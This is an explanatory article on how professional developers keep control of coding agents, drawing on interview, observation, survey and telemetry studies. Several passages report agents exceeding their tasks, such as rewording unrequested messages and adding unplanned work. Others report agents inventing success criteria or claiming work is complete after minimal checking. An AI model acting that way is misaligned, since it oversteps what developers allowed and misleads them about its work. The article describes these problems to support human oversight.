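# How professional developers keep control of coding agents, according to interview and observation studies

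## Coding agents and the ways of studying their users

A coding agent is an AI tool that reads and edits a codebase (the files that make up a program), runs commands and responds to the results over many steps. Well-known examples are Claude Code, Codex and the agent mode of the code editor Cursor. Since 2025, researchers have interviewed, observed and surveyed professional software developers who use these tools. Most of their studies find that experienced developers plan, limit and check an agent's work rather than hand over whole tasks. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) reached this conclusion in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* after observing 13 developers at work and surveying 99 others. The title refers to vibe coding, which means building software by prompting an agent and accepting its code without reading it.

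*How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) defines a coding agent as a language model combined with a harness. The harness is ordinary software, needed because a language model alone produces only text. According to *How coding agents work*, by the programmer Simon Willison, the harness gives the model a list of tools, such as one that runs a command, and the model requests a tool by writing a line in a set format. The harness runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation. It then sends the whole conversation back, because the model keeps no memory between calls. This loop repeats until the model writes a reply that requests no tool. A chat assistant in a web browser usually cannot access the developer's files, so the developer has to copy its suggestions by hand. Huang and colleagues excluded such assistants from their definition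 of an agent.

### One task, from prompt to commit

Suppose an online shop's order form accepts a quantity of minus three, and a developer wants to fix this. The developer starts an agent in the project's folder. The harness first loads the instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which contains standing rules and facts about the project. It might include the command that runs the project's tests and a list of folders the agent must leave alone. The developer then types a prompt asking the agent to make the form reject any quantity below one and to add a test for the change.

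The developer does not have to say which file contains the fault. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the company's agent searches for relevant files, reads several of them, edits the code and runs tests to check the result. A test is a short program that runs a piece of the code on a known input and compares the outcome with the correct one. Here it would submit minus three and expect an error. If the test fails, the error message goes into the conversation and the agent tries another edit. At this stage, a type checker often also looks for values of the wrong kind, such as text where the code needs a number, and a linter often scans the code for likely mistakes and breaches of style. Ververs and colleagues studied the published accounts of four early adopters, whose agents used tests, linters and type checkers to check their own output.

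A coding agent may need the developer's permission for some steps. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's Manual mode asks for permission before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second model reviews actions in the developer's place and blocks those it classes as risky. Manual approval was the default in February 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the switch for individual and team subscriptions from 14 August, and by November new sessions in the terminal (the text window in which developers type commands) started in auto mode on every plan. A developer fixing the order form in late 2026 might therefore see no permission requests. Approving an action also differs from reviewing code, because allowing the test command to run does not show whether the new code is good.

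Code review starts with the diff, the line-by-line display of what a change adds and removes. For the order form, it might show four new lines in one function and a new test. It might also show that the agent reworded every error message on the page, which the developer had not requested. Eight of the 13 developers whom Huang and colleagues observed said that agents might do more than asked. The developer can accept the change, reject it, correct it by hand or send another prompt. Claude Code copies each file before editing it, so the developer can also return to the earlier version, but these copies do not cover a changed database or a program already released to customers. The developer can also step in before the review, by interrupting the agent while it works or by starting it in plan mode, in which the agent reads the code and proposes a plan but normally cannot edit until the developer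 approves.

Once satisfied with the changes, the developer commits them or tells the agent to do so. Commits are made in version control software, usually Git, which keeps a project's history. Willison, in *Using Git with coding agents*, describes a repository as a folder whose changes Git can track, and a commit as a timestamped bundle of changes with a message and a named author. Developers often work on a branch, a separate line of changes that they later merge into the main version. In a team, the developer commonly opens a pull request to show colleagues the diff and ask them to approve the merge. A second person may therefore read the code after the agent session has ended, and a record of the session will not show this.

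Real sessions tend to be longer than this one. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that a typical Claude Code session has about four prompts, each of which sets off around ten actions by the agent. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In a quarter of these sessions, people wrote all the committed code themselves and used the agent to explain code, find faults or operate Git.

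### Delegation, control and autonomy

In the order-form example, the developer delegated all the typing to the agent but read every line and kept control. Delegation means giving the agent a piece of work, however closely anyone checks it. Control means steering the design and implementation by planning, limiting and checking the work, whoever types the code.

Nine of the 13 developers observed by Huang and colleagues reviewed every change the agent made, and five of those nine also had the agent type the corrections. Counting who typed what would make these five appear to have handed over nearly everything. A careless developer who accepted a diff unread would have delegated the same typing and, if the diff needed no corrections, ended up with the same repository.

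Baumann and colleagues found that the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code in 41% of sessions. They call these sessions vibe coding, but their measure doesn't account for whether a person read the code, so "agent-written sessions" is a safer name.

Autonomy is how much the agent does without a person directing, approving or correcting it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) treats it as a feature of a particular deployment that depends on the model, how the user oversees it and how the product is designed. More autonomy does not necessarily mean less control, because a developer can exercise control before and after the agent runs. A developer who writes a detailed plan, leaves the agent alone for forty minutes and then reads the whole diff keeps more control than one who approves thirty commands one by one without looking at any of them, even though the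 first developer's agent has more autonomy.

Developers can also keep some kinds of decisions and delegate others. For its study of expertise, Anthropic had a model list the decisions in each session and attribute each one to the person or the agent. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) and about 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write). This is consistent with developers directing the work and delegating the implementation, but the figures do not cover whether people checked the agent's work.

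In the survey by Ververs and colleagues, users and non-users of agents overwhelmingly agreed that developers should be responsible for an agent's mistakes. A developer can sincerely hold this norm and still only skim the agent's code changes.

### What each research method records and misses

In a semi-structured interview, the researcher brings a list of questions and departs from it to follow up on the answers. Interviews are useful for learning developers' reasons, such as why one refuses to let an agent choose the database. But the answers depend on memory and candour, and a developer who says "I review everything" may be describing what they intend to do. Huang and colleagues reduced this problem by holding their 30-minute interviews straight after watching the same person work, so that they could ask about what they had just seen.

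In the think-aloud observations, participants said what was on their minds as they worked, in 45-minute sessions over video calls. They used their usual tools on tasks they chose themselves, and five of them worked on production software, which customers or colleagues rely on. An observer can see the actual prompts and whether the developer opens the diff, and can hear the developer's reasons. However, an observer cannot see faults that may surface after the session, and people may well check more carefully in front of a researcher than they do alone.

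Researchers commonly use thematic analysis to reduce long interview and observation transcripts to findings. They attach short labels, called codes, to passages and then group related codes into themes. For example, one respondent to the survey by Huang and colleagues wrote, "I am always reading the output and steering". An analyst might code that as "reads output" and later place it under a theme about control. For the observations in that study, two researchers built a first list of codes from two sessions, divided the remaining sessions between them and met after every two to settle new codes. They coded the survey answers separately, and two members of the team then clustered the codes from both parts. They reached agreement by discussion and did not calculate how often the coders agreed.

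The method preserves detail that a questionnaire would lose, but its counts are easy to misread. Huang and colleagues report that 43 of the 99 survey respondents mentioned the need for clear context and explicit instructions in prompts. The other 56 may also write clear, explicit prompts but not have mentioned it.

With a survey, researchers can reach more people and ask them all the same questions. Ververs and colleagues ran theirs in August and September 2026 and kept 242 of 413 response records. They discarded the rest mostly because respondents had skipped too many of the central questions. Respondents placed 19 kinds of task on a five-point scale from "human" to "agent". They could then describe in a free-text box how they would like to work with an agent, which allowed for answers the researchers had not foreseen. The researchers used a coding agent to code these answers. They supplied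 the main ideas and kept control of the process, while the agent added minor ideas and did the laborious part.

Researchers cannot follow up on a puzzling answer in a survey, and the results depend heavily on how the questions are worded. In the 19 items, respondents said who *should* do each task, so their answers are preferences. In their survey, Huang and colleagues asked respondents about their most recent use of an agent, which ties the answers to a real event but still relies on respondents' accounts of it.

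Telemetry, the usage records that a tool collects automatically, does not rely on self-report. It can cover hundreds of thousands of sessions and show how long an agent ran, how often people interrupted it and which requests they approved. It misses whatever happens outside the tool, including a review by a colleague, and it records what people did but not why. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. The company suspects that many of them click by reflex, but this cannot be determined from the approval rate alone, because a click is recorded the same way whether or not the person has read the command. Privacy rules keep Anthropic's researchers from reading the underlying data, so they have a model interpret and classify the sessions, and its errors carry over into their results. The researchers also cannot tell whether anyone went on to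 use the code.

The logs that Baumann and colleagues gathered are more detailed. They contain the full text of prompts and replies, every tool call, and the resulting commits, with a record of whether the person or the agent wrote each line. A researcher can follow a correction from the developer's complaint to the code that was kept. The logs don't include work the developer did before or after the session, or show what the developer read without commenting.

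### From autocomplete to day-long tasks

AI entered everyday programming in 2021 as autocomplete that proposed the next few lines while the developer typed. Chat assistants followed, and then tools that could act on files directly. Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code on 24 February 2025. Willison (2025) noted that day that it could edit files and run commands, so it could revise code and test it. According to Ververs and colleagues, coding agents existed earlier as research prototypes and became mainstream with this release.

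They place a second turning point in November 2025, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 made agents markedly more reliable. The research organisation METR estimated that this model could complete, half of the time, software tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. This "time horizon" measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs for it, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

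Huang and colleagues did their fieldwork between August and October 2025, just before the November jump. Their participants judged the agents available at that time unfit for complex work.

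## Why developers say they keep control

Huang and colleagues recorded several grounds for caution besides the weakness of the agents available in 2025. They give four reasons why experienced developers avoid vibe coding. First, these developers follow engineering principles that are hard to teach an agent. Second, they work on production software with real stakeholders. Third, they have fixed requirements and know the codebase better than the agent does, so handing over the implementation leads to frustrating rounds of correction. Fourth, when an agent fails in a field the developer does not know, fixing the problem can take a long time.

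In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 developers and then analysed 102 Reddit threads from May to August 2026. They identified three demands of supervising agents that recurred across stages of the work: developers had to keep the agent's work in line with their intent, enforce quality beyond task completion, and continue to understand code they had not written. Because the researchers chose threads with the most passages about supervision, the threads show what supervising developers worry about but not how many developers supervise.

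Six arguments for keeping control appear in these accounts and in the blog posts and survey answers that Ververs and colleagues analysed. Some depend on agents being unreliable or ill-informed, so they would weaken as agents improve. Others would apply even to an agent that made no mistakes.

### Quality standards that are hard to convey

Code can meet every requirement and still be hard to read or change. Developers who recognise such faults on sight may be unable to list them all beforehand, so someone with that judgement has to review the result. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, 67 of 99 respondents named qualities such as correctness and readability among their priorities when working with agents. One developer on Reddit complained of "lazy, sloppy, repetitive, and overly defensive code" even with solid tests in place.

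The programmer Armin Ronacher, one of the four early adopters whose writings Ververs and colleagues studied, asked an agent for a rate limiter, which caps how many requests a client may send in a given time. The result worked, but it stored its data poorly and lacked jitter, the small random delays that stop many clients from retrying at the same instant. Ronacher thought someone who knows rate limiters could fix these flaws easily, but he considered them dangerous for anyone else. A simple test that sent too many requests and expected a refusal would probably have passed despite the flaws.

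However, developers can put any standard they can state into an instruction file or an automatic check. Two of the 13 developers whom Huang and colleagues observed had written rules for readable code or test-driven development, and one Reddit developer, tired of repeating the same review comments, built a linter to replace them. The argument therefore applies only to standards that developers don't notice until they see them broken. A participant in the study by Park and colleagues explained that a plan never captures all of a developer's intent, that the agent guesses to fill some of the gaps, and that these gaps become visible only at review.

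Standards also vary within one project. Mitchell Hashimoto, another of the early adopters, kept simulation code he called "pretty gross" because it would not be in the released program. Elsewhere in the same feature, he threw away working code because it took the wrong approach. Better agents might learn these distinctions from a project's history, which would weaken this reason for keeping control but not remove it.

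### Accountability for what ships

One respondent to the survey by Huang and colleagues said they reviewed all agent output independently because developers are responsible for the software that reaches users and cannot take responsibility for code they have not checked.

All four early adopters believe they cannot pass responsibility to an agent, but Ververs and colleagues found that each frames ownership of the outcome differently. Ronacher believes ownership cannot be transferred, whoever wrote the code, and he still reviews every line as if he had written it himself. For Hashimoto, ownership means that a human makes the final judgement before release, and he urges others never to ship AI-written code without a thorough manual review. Simon Willison says developers have a duty to deliver code they have proved to work, by trying it out by hand and adding an automated test that fails if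 someone removes the change. Peter Steinberger looks after the architecture and checks selectively. He knows how the parts of his systems fit together but says he does not read most of the code.

In the wider survey, 90% of agent users and 94% of non-users agreed that a developer should be just as accountable for an agent's defective code as for their own. The researchers asked this after asking who should do which task, so that thinking about accountability would not lead respondents to assign more work to people. Most respondents (86% of users, 77% of non-users) also accepted that a defect can come from an error by the AI tool, the person, or both, so they were willing to hold a developer accountable even for a fault that the agent had caused.

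The weak point is the premise that nobody can answer for code they have not checked, since managers answer for work they have not read. An engineering manager who approves a release relies on test results, other people's reviews and the team's record. Steinberger accepts the same responsibility as Ronacher and reads far less. Accountability requires good grounds for confidence, and reading every line is only one way to get them. One possible objection is that a manager's confidence rests partly on employees who answer for their own work, whereas an agent bears no consequences. That is a reason to have some human check, but not a reason to choose any particular one.

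In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) examined whether developers who feel more accountable are more reluctant to give AI autonomy. They surveyed 448 developers at Microsoft about AI tools in general, not only agents. The developers rated how accountable they felt for various tasks and wrote down where they did and did not want AI. The researchers then graded the written answers by how much autonomy each allowed. An increase of one standard deviation in felt accountability was associated with 18% lower odds of letting AI produce the work instead of only making suggestions. Felt accountability had no clear association with the next step up, making the developer's approval optional, although if accountability leads developers to keep control, its effect should be strongest there.

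A more capable agent would give developers grounds for confidence with less reading. It would not change who answers when the software fails.

### Safety-critical and enterprise work

In some organisations, individual developers do not decide how much checking accountability requires. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields from telecommunications to banking in March and April 2026. The interviews cover AI built into products as well as AI used to write code, so some of the reasons apply only indirectly to coding agents.

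Company policy is one reason developers keep control. An engineering lead at a retail bank said the bank requires a person in the loop for every AI system. The lead also considered an auditable process part of trustworthiness, and reported that staff were copying AI output into their work without recording where it came from. A missing record is a problem for an organisation that may have to reconstruct a decision years later, even if the code is correct.

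An architect of driver-assistance systems gave a different reason, the lack of any accepted way to prove that AI-based work is safe enough. The architect's target is a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one failure in more than 11,000 years of continuous running. Engineers cannot test for that long, so they build an assurance case, a structured argument with evidence that the system meets its target. The architect said that the tools and methods for such a case do not yet exist, and treats human review as the main safeguard for now. But a person cannot demonstrate such a low failure rate by reading diffs either, so the missing methods are a better argument for keeping agents away from the most critical components than for reading their output more carefully.

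Legal requirements can persist however good the technology becomes, though governments can change them. An architect of defence surveillance systems said that national law currently requires human responsibility for lethal decisions by autonomous systems, and that this law, rather than any technical limit, was the binding constraint. The architect also expected the legal framework to change quickly in an active conflict. This example concerns the product, not how engineers write its code.

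### Understanding code that somebody has to maintain

To maintain a program, developers need to understand it well enough to find its faults and predict what a change will break. Accepting an agent's code doesn't build that understanding the way writing it would, so developers read the changes or write some of the code themselves. In Park and colleagues' Reddit material, one developer reads the agent's code to preserve a mental model of it, and another periodically rewrites one risky function by hand "just to keep the map in my head". Hashimoto removes fixes he does not understand, even if they work. A financial analytics practitioner interviewed by Bosch and colleagues worried that agents produce code faster than people can understand it, leading to hidden bugs.

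The survey by Ververs and colleagues offers some support. Respondents chose between dividing the work cleanly, which leaves the developer free until the result is ready to judge, and collaborating throughout, which requires continuous attention but gives "a good grasp of the result". For a familiar change that is easy to check, 34% of agent users leaned towards collaborating. For unfamiliar or subtle work they would have to maintain, 78% did. The description of the unfamiliar or subtle work also said that mistakes would not be obvious, so the answers don't show whether respondents wanted to understand the work, catch errors, or both.

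The best objection is that developers can now learn how code works when they need to. Willison reports that a model can explain part of an existing system in a minute or two. Agents may also do the maintenance, and Steinberger organizes his codebases for agents to navigate rather than for himself. Professional developers have also always maintained code that other people wrote, by learning its structure and looking up the rest.

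A developer still needs to know enough to tell a sound explanation from a wrong one, but might only need to know the architecture, not every function. Developers can learn the architecture through planning as well as by reading diffs. One developer on Reddit gained a very clear understanding of the features and architecture from detailed planning, before the agent had written any code.

### Knowledge that the agent lacks

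Much of what a developer knows about a program is not in its files. For example, an invoice may go out two days late because one large customer once asked for that, and an agent that sees only the code may remove the delay. De La Cruz (2026) argues in *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering* that generated code does not automatically follow hidden design decisions and unstated constraints. The paper draws on published research and public statements, not interviews with developers. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, 15 responses described agents as unsuitable for business logic and other work that needs domain knowledge, and two described them as suitable. Another respondent found that the agent often wrote new code for functions that core libraries already contained.

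Missing knowledge also helps explain why developers struggle to keep an agent aligned with their intent. Agents make assumptions about whatever a plan leaves out. Park and colleagues quote developers on Reddit who describe agents that invent or change success criteria and add unplanned work. One of these developers observed that an agent starts to build on its own earlier assumptions over a long session.

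However, an agent can find anything that someone has written down, and this part of the argument is already getting weaker. The early adopters of 2025 kept the task of judging which information matters for a job, whereas agent users in 2026 assigned it to person and agent about equally. But even with a better model, an agent can't find knowledge that exists only in people's heads. Someone has to pass on what a client said in a meeting, for example, though writing it down once may be enough.

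Sometimes an agent lacks information about what the developer wants because the developer has not decided yet. Steinberger says he rarely has a complete picture of what he wants and finds out by playing with what the agent builds. He would therefore still need to be involved even if the agent were better informed.

### The cost of a run that goes wrong

The fifth argument is that keeping control can save time. A respondent to the survey by Huang and colleagues warned that an agent without specific instructions can go so far astray that undoing its changes takes longer than the agent saved. Developers on Reddit likewise watch agents work so they can catch a mistake before the agent builds on it.

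This argument assumes that supervising a run takes less time than it saves. If supervision always catches the fault early, it saves time on average when *s* < *p* × *d*, where *s* is the minutes spent supervising a run, *p* is the probability that the run goes wrong, and *d* is the minutes of repair saved by catching the fault early. If one run in five goes wrong and catching the fault early saves an hour, supervision saves time on average as long as it takes less than twelve minutes per run. If one run in fifty goes wrong, the limit is 72 seconds.

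Developers can also discard a failed run instead of repairing it. Hashimoto sometimes lets an agent attempt a difficult bug while he researches it himself, because he loses very little if the attempt fails. This works when the failure is obvious and the change is separate from other work. It doesn't help when a fault surfaces months after release and other code depends on the change.

This reason for keeping control should fade as agents fail less often. It may fade more slowly than the drop in failures suggests, because developers who trust an agent give it longer tasks, and a mistake early in a long task can take more work to undo.

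### Skill and enjoyment

Judging an agent's code takes much the same ability as writing it, and that ability declines without practice. A developer who hands over all the work may therefore lose the ability to supervise the agent. For this reason, one respondent to the survey by Ververs and colleagues wanted to keep doing some work alone, without being judged for working more slowly. Among agent users in that survey, 58% worried about relying too much on AI tools, and this concern did not change with heavier use.

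Practitioners interviewed by Bosch and colleagues had the same worry about whole organisations. One said senior engineers become much more productive with AI, while juniors, who lack the knowledge to check its output, become less effective. Companies that sideline their juniors now may later have too few experienced engineers.

The need to maintain skills is a reason for regular practice more than for controlling every task, since a developer could stay in practice by occasionally writing a feature by hand. The argument is also partly circular, because developers would need less of the skill used to supervise agents if agents needed less supervision.

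Some developers' views on control reflect what they enjoy more than any argument, and not all of them favour keeping it. Only 14 of the 154 free-text answers that Ververs and colleagues analysed expressed a pure preference of this kind. One respondent valued software as a craft, while another, after almost 30 years of coding, never wanted to write a line again. Developers who love writing code may also be reluctant to review it. The respondent who valued the craft soon found reading and judging the agent's code boring, and feared ending up just signing off on whatever the agent reported as working.

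Even so, the Microsoft survey suggests that attachment to the work matters more than developers' stated reasons imply. Choudhuri and colleagues had respondents rate tasks for importance, accountability, mental demand and "identity", meaning how far they identified with a task and enjoyed it for its own sake. Only identity was associated with the overall level of autonomy that developers accepted, with higher ratings linked to less autonomy. Higher identity ratings were also associated with 22% lower odds of making the developer's approval optional, while higher mental demand was associated with 20% higher odds. These effects are small, and all the ratings, personal traits and task categories together explained only about 7% of the variation in accepted autonomy. Adding stable differences between individuals raised this to 49%.

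### What better agents would change

Huang and colleagues expected better agents to reduce the need for line-by-line review, but predicted that production software would still need human supervision. The free-text answers from 2026 partly support this prediction. Ververs and colleagues tagged 37 passages in which respondents wanted to work closely with the agent so that they would understand the code, and 16 in which they wanted to because the agent was unreliable. The tagging was too loose for exact comparison, but it suggests that making agents reliable would not remove the main reason developers want to work closely with them.

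Developers can nevertheless supervise agents much less while still being expected to remain accountable. In the same survey, 68% of agent users said they let AI tools do more of their work as they gain experience, and 36% said they trust the tools more than themselves for many tasks. Park and colleagues report that practitioners now debate whether people need to review every change or only the high-risk ones. A consultant on underwater vehicles told Bosch and colleagues that people must always be in the loop at the start, and that organisations could then "incrementally release the human" as their confidence in a system grows.

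## Choosing what to delegate and how large each step is

Before an agent starts work, a developer who wants to keep control has to decide which tasks to give it and how much it may do before a person looks at the result. The two decisions are separate. A developer might give an agent a whole database migration but check it after every table, or give it only trivial chores and let it work through forty of them unattended.

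### Which tasks go to the agent

Huang and colleagues asked their 99 survey respondents what agents had done well and badly on a recent task, and which kinds of work they preferred to do with or without agents. The researchers sorted the answers into types of task and counted how many respondents described agents as suitable or unsuitable for each. Fifty-nine types came up in at least five responses, including these:

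| Type of task | Suitable | Unsuitable | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small or simple tasks | 33 | 1 | Maybe suitable |
| Following a well-defined plan | 28 | 2 | Maybe suitable |
| Tedious or repetitive tasks | 26 | 0 | Maybe suitable |
| Boilerplate (routine code that varies little between programs) | 25 | 0 | Maybe suitable |
| Documentation | 20 | 0 | Maybe suitable |
| Writing tests | 19 | 2 | Maybe suitable |
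| General refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) | 18 | 3 | Maybe suitable |
| General debugging | 12 | 8 | Controversial |
| High-level plans and design | 13 | 23 | Controversial |
| Finished code in one attempt | 5 | 23 | Maybe unsuitable |
| Existing or legacy code | 3 | 17 | Maybe unsuitable |
| Complex tasks | 3 | 16 | Maybe unsuitable |
| Business logic and domain knowledge | 2 | 15 | Maybe unsuitable |
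| High-stakes or privacy-sensitive tasks | 0 | 8 | Maybe unsuitable |
| Vague or open-ended tasks | 0 | 7 | Maybe unsuitable |

A type of task is "maybe suitable" if favourable responses outnumber unfavourable ones by at least 2.5 to 1, "maybe unsuitable" if the reverse is true, and "controversial" otherwise. The researchers chose these thresholds by judgement, and different thresholds would reclassify a few types. At 1.5 to 1, general debugging would be "maybe suitable" and high-level design "maybe unsuitable". Boilerplate and business logic are far from the thresholds.

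Some of the counts are small, and only seven people mentioned vague tasks. Some of the task types are also partly circular, since a developer may call a task complex because the agent failed at it. One observed developer had used agents to move a project to React, a popular library for building web interfaces, in three days instead of the two weeks or so he would have needed alone. He did not think anyone had found a bug since. Many people would have called that task complex beforehand, but the researchers suspected that it went well because React is so common and existing code gave the agent a pattern to follow.

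Developers may disagree less about using agents for high-level design than the counts suggest, because some who use them for it want criticism rather than decisions. One observed developer asked an agent to challenge a proposal. A survey respondent who preferred to keep agents out of high-level planning still talked plans through with one to find blind spots. No respondent thought agents could replace human decision-making.

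In free-text answers collected by Ververs and colleagues in 2026, respondents named conditions for delegating work more than types of task. They would leave a task to the agent if they knew clearly what they wanted and could easily check the result. These two conditions explain much of the table. Boilerplate usually meets both. With business logic, it is often unclear what the code should do because the rule exists only in people's heads. Changes to legacy code are often hard to check because they can break something that no test covers. A developer can also make a task more suitable for delegation by deciding what the result should be or writing a test for it.

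The counts reflect developers' views of the models they had in late 2025, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that suitability may have changed since then. Newer surveys show a similar order. For *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 and asked how independently they let agents work on 11 activities. About half gave agents a high degree of autonomy in testing (53%) and documentation (51%), compared with 34% in planning. At Microsoft, Choudhuri and colleagues found that the odds of accepting more autonomy were 58% lower for design and planning than for development work, and 67% higher for a category that combined testing, code review and security. In 74% of responses, developers still wanted AI to do no more than produce work for their approval.

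The type of activity is a poor guide to what a developer will delegate. Wu and colleagues found that differences between activities explained only 2% of the variation in autonomy ratings, while differences between developers explained 28%. The remaining 70% may include measurement error and individual patterns, such as a developer who trusts agents with planning but not with tests. Developers sometimes keep a task for reasons unrelated to the agent's ability. Half of the respondents (51%) worked without an agent when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill.

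### How much the agent does before a person looks

Few of the developers surveyed in 2025 expected an agent given a whole task in a single prompt to produce code they could use unchanged. The survey recorded opinions, not success rates, but this result is consistent with how the 13 developers observed by Huang and colleagues worked. A researcher counted the steps in each prompt and plan, treating every to-do item, command or question as one step, and the number of steps the agent carried out per prompt. Two developers had built plans of 70 and 71 steps with an agent's help, but neither let the agent carry out more than six steps at a time. The median developer averaged 1.8 steps per prompt.

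Two other developers each had an agent carry out many more steps from a single prompt, 12 in one case and 13 in the other. Both knew their field well and reviewed every change, so they still read the agent's work, but later than they would have with smaller steps. Step counts are a poor measure of the amount of code, because "rename this variable" and "add a login page" each count as one step.

In one of the prompts, a developer described a whole feature but asked the agent for only the first step. The feature would let users score annotations (highlighted passages of text) from 1 to 4. The developer explained how scoring should work on screen, left one panel out for the time being, and listed three steps: add a score field to the data, make the program respond to the number keys, and display the score beside each annotation. The agent could therefore choose a data format that suited the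 later steps, and the developer had only a small change to check before the agent built on it.

The early adopters in the study by Ververs and colleagues limit the size of a step for different reasons. Ronacher creates chunks the size of a pull request so that he can review them. Steinberger, who reads little of the code, thinks about a change's "blast radius", meaning how long it will take and how many files it will touch. If he made several large changes at once, he could not commit each one separately and would find it much harder to undo one that went wrong.

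The size of a delegated step also depends on what the software is for. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports that participants working on production-grade enterprise software usually delegated small, well-bounded tasks, which typically took an agent a minute or less. For a prototype, one participant let an agent run for 20 to 25 minutes, and an advanced user gave examples of 15 to 20 minutes. The researchers did not set out to measure usage, and run times depend on the model's speed, so the contrast is more informative than the exact times.

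An agent limited to a fixed number of steps may stop when there is nothing to decide, or continue past a bad assumption in the middle of a step. Developers can instead specify the conditions under which it should stop. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of respondents wanted agents to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted them to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Conditions work best when the agent can easily detect them, such as a change to a file that handles payments. Ambiguity is a less reliable condition because an agent can misread an instruction without detecting that it was ambiguous.

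Some developers now let the agent divide up the work. The early adopters of 2025 mostly split tasks into reviewable chunks themselves. When Ververs and colleagues surveyed agent users in 2026, 43% thought the agent should do all or most of the splitting, 30% would share it equally, and 27% would leave all or most of it to the person. Far more of them, 83%, thought the person should make all or most of the decision about what a task must achieve.

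### Planning techniques

The longer an agent works without review, the better its instructions need to be. In the Reddit discussions that Park and colleagues analysed, developers concentrated their effort on the plan, and one reported that agents could then run for days without interruption. Another instead used planning to break features into smaller pieces than when programming by hand, and had more success.

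Developers limit the agent's work in several ways. They state non-goals, which are things the agent should not do, such as rewriting a particular part of the code. One developer writes a "change contract" before prompting, which lists the files the agent may change, the expected behaviour and what the agent must not touch. Another writes a one-line definition of done, for example that a certain test passes and nothing outside one file changes, so any other work is outside the task. An agent can disregard any of these instructions, whereas a restricted permission would block the edit.

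Developers can also decide the structure of the code before delegating. One developer writes pseudocode, a rough outline of a program in a mix of code and ordinary language, and has the agent fill it in. This keeps the agent to what the developer asked for and ensures that the developer knows the design. Hashimoto similarly gives the agent a file of unfinished functions, descriptive names and to-do comments. The technique suits developers who already know what structure they want, and it takes up some of the time that delegation was meant to save.

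Other techniques help developers find what a plan leaves out. One developer describes a feature and then runs a saved command called "/grill-me", which makes the agent ask questions until nothing important is missing. Some have a second model criticise the plan. In one case, Claude writes the plan, Codex reviews it, and the two exchange comments until they agree.

A second model reviewing a plan may spot an error that the plan does not handle, or a simpler design. But it has no more information than the first model about things like what a colleague promised a customer, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that the plan matches what the developer wants. The agent can get that information by interviewing the developer, if it asks the right question and the developer knows the answer.

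An agent can also lose track of a good plan during a long task. Some developers refer back to the plan in every step, and others use tools that repeat the goal with each prompt.

### From a vague request to a scoped one

Suppose the online shop with the faulty order form now wants customers to be able to cancel orders. A developer could simply type "Let customers cancel their orders". An agent might write working code in response and still get the task wrong in several ways. Here is a scoped version of the request, with a misreading that each line rules out:

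| Line in the request | Misreading it rules out |
|---|---|
| Customers can cancel their own orders until the warehouse has packed them. | Customers can cancel orders that are already in the post. |
| Mark the order as cancelled and keep the record. | The agent deletes the order, and the accounts no longer add up. |
| Do not refund the payment. Staff do that by hand. | The agent connects cancellation to the payment system and starts sending money back. |
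| Check the order's status in the same way as the existing change-of-address function. Add no new libraries. | The agent builds a general system for managing order statuses. |
| Change only the order code and its tests. | The agent tidies up the customer account pages as well. |
| The work is done when tests show that a customer can cancel an unpacked order but not a packed one, and all existing tests still pass. | The agent tries one successful cancellation and reports that the work is complete. |
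| Step 1 is the cancellation rule, step 2 is the button and step 3 is the confirmation email. Do only step 1 now. | The agent builds all three before anyone has checked the rule. |

Developers report problems like these. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, respondents most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%). Other reasons were that it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). In the example, an agent that let customers cancel parcels already in the post would have misunderstood the task. Building a general system for order statuses would be overcomplicated, and tidying up the account pages would go beyond the request.

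The scoped request still does not cover whether the cancelled goods go back into stock, so the agent will have to ask or guess. An agent that interviewed the developer might well raise the question. If the developer doesn't know the answer, the next step is to ask whoever runs the warehouse.

The limits can also be wrong. If the code that checks whether an order is packed belongs in a file the developer has ruled out, an agent that follows the limits may write a second copy of it in a permitted file. A developer who doesn't know the codebase well can first have the agent find the relevant files without changing anything, and then set the limits.

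### When the plan costs more than the task

A scoped request takes several minutes to write, and a developer could make many small changes by hand in that time. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 59% said they work without an agent when doing the task themselves would be faster or easier, and 38% said they do so when guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than the task. A developer on Reddit, quoted by Park and colleagues, makes "surgical edits" by hand if they would take longer to describe than to make.

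As a rough example, if a developer spends 10 minutes writing a request and 15 minutes reviewing the result, delegation saves time only on tasks that would take more than 25 minutes by hand. A round of correction that takes another 10 minutes raises that threshold to 35 minutes. The objection therefore holds for small tasks, where a short request or a manual edit is better.

Planning a larger task adds less work than it may seem to, because much of the work in a plan is necessary anyway. For example, someone has to decide whether customers can cancel a packed order, though a developer writing the code by hand might decide while typing. Delegation adds the work of writing that decision down and explaining things about the codebase that the developer already knows. A plan can also shorten the review. In a post quoted by Ververs and colleagues, Willison says that code takes much less effort to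 review if it follows his own specification, since he has already chosen the approach and only needs to confirm that the agent followed it.

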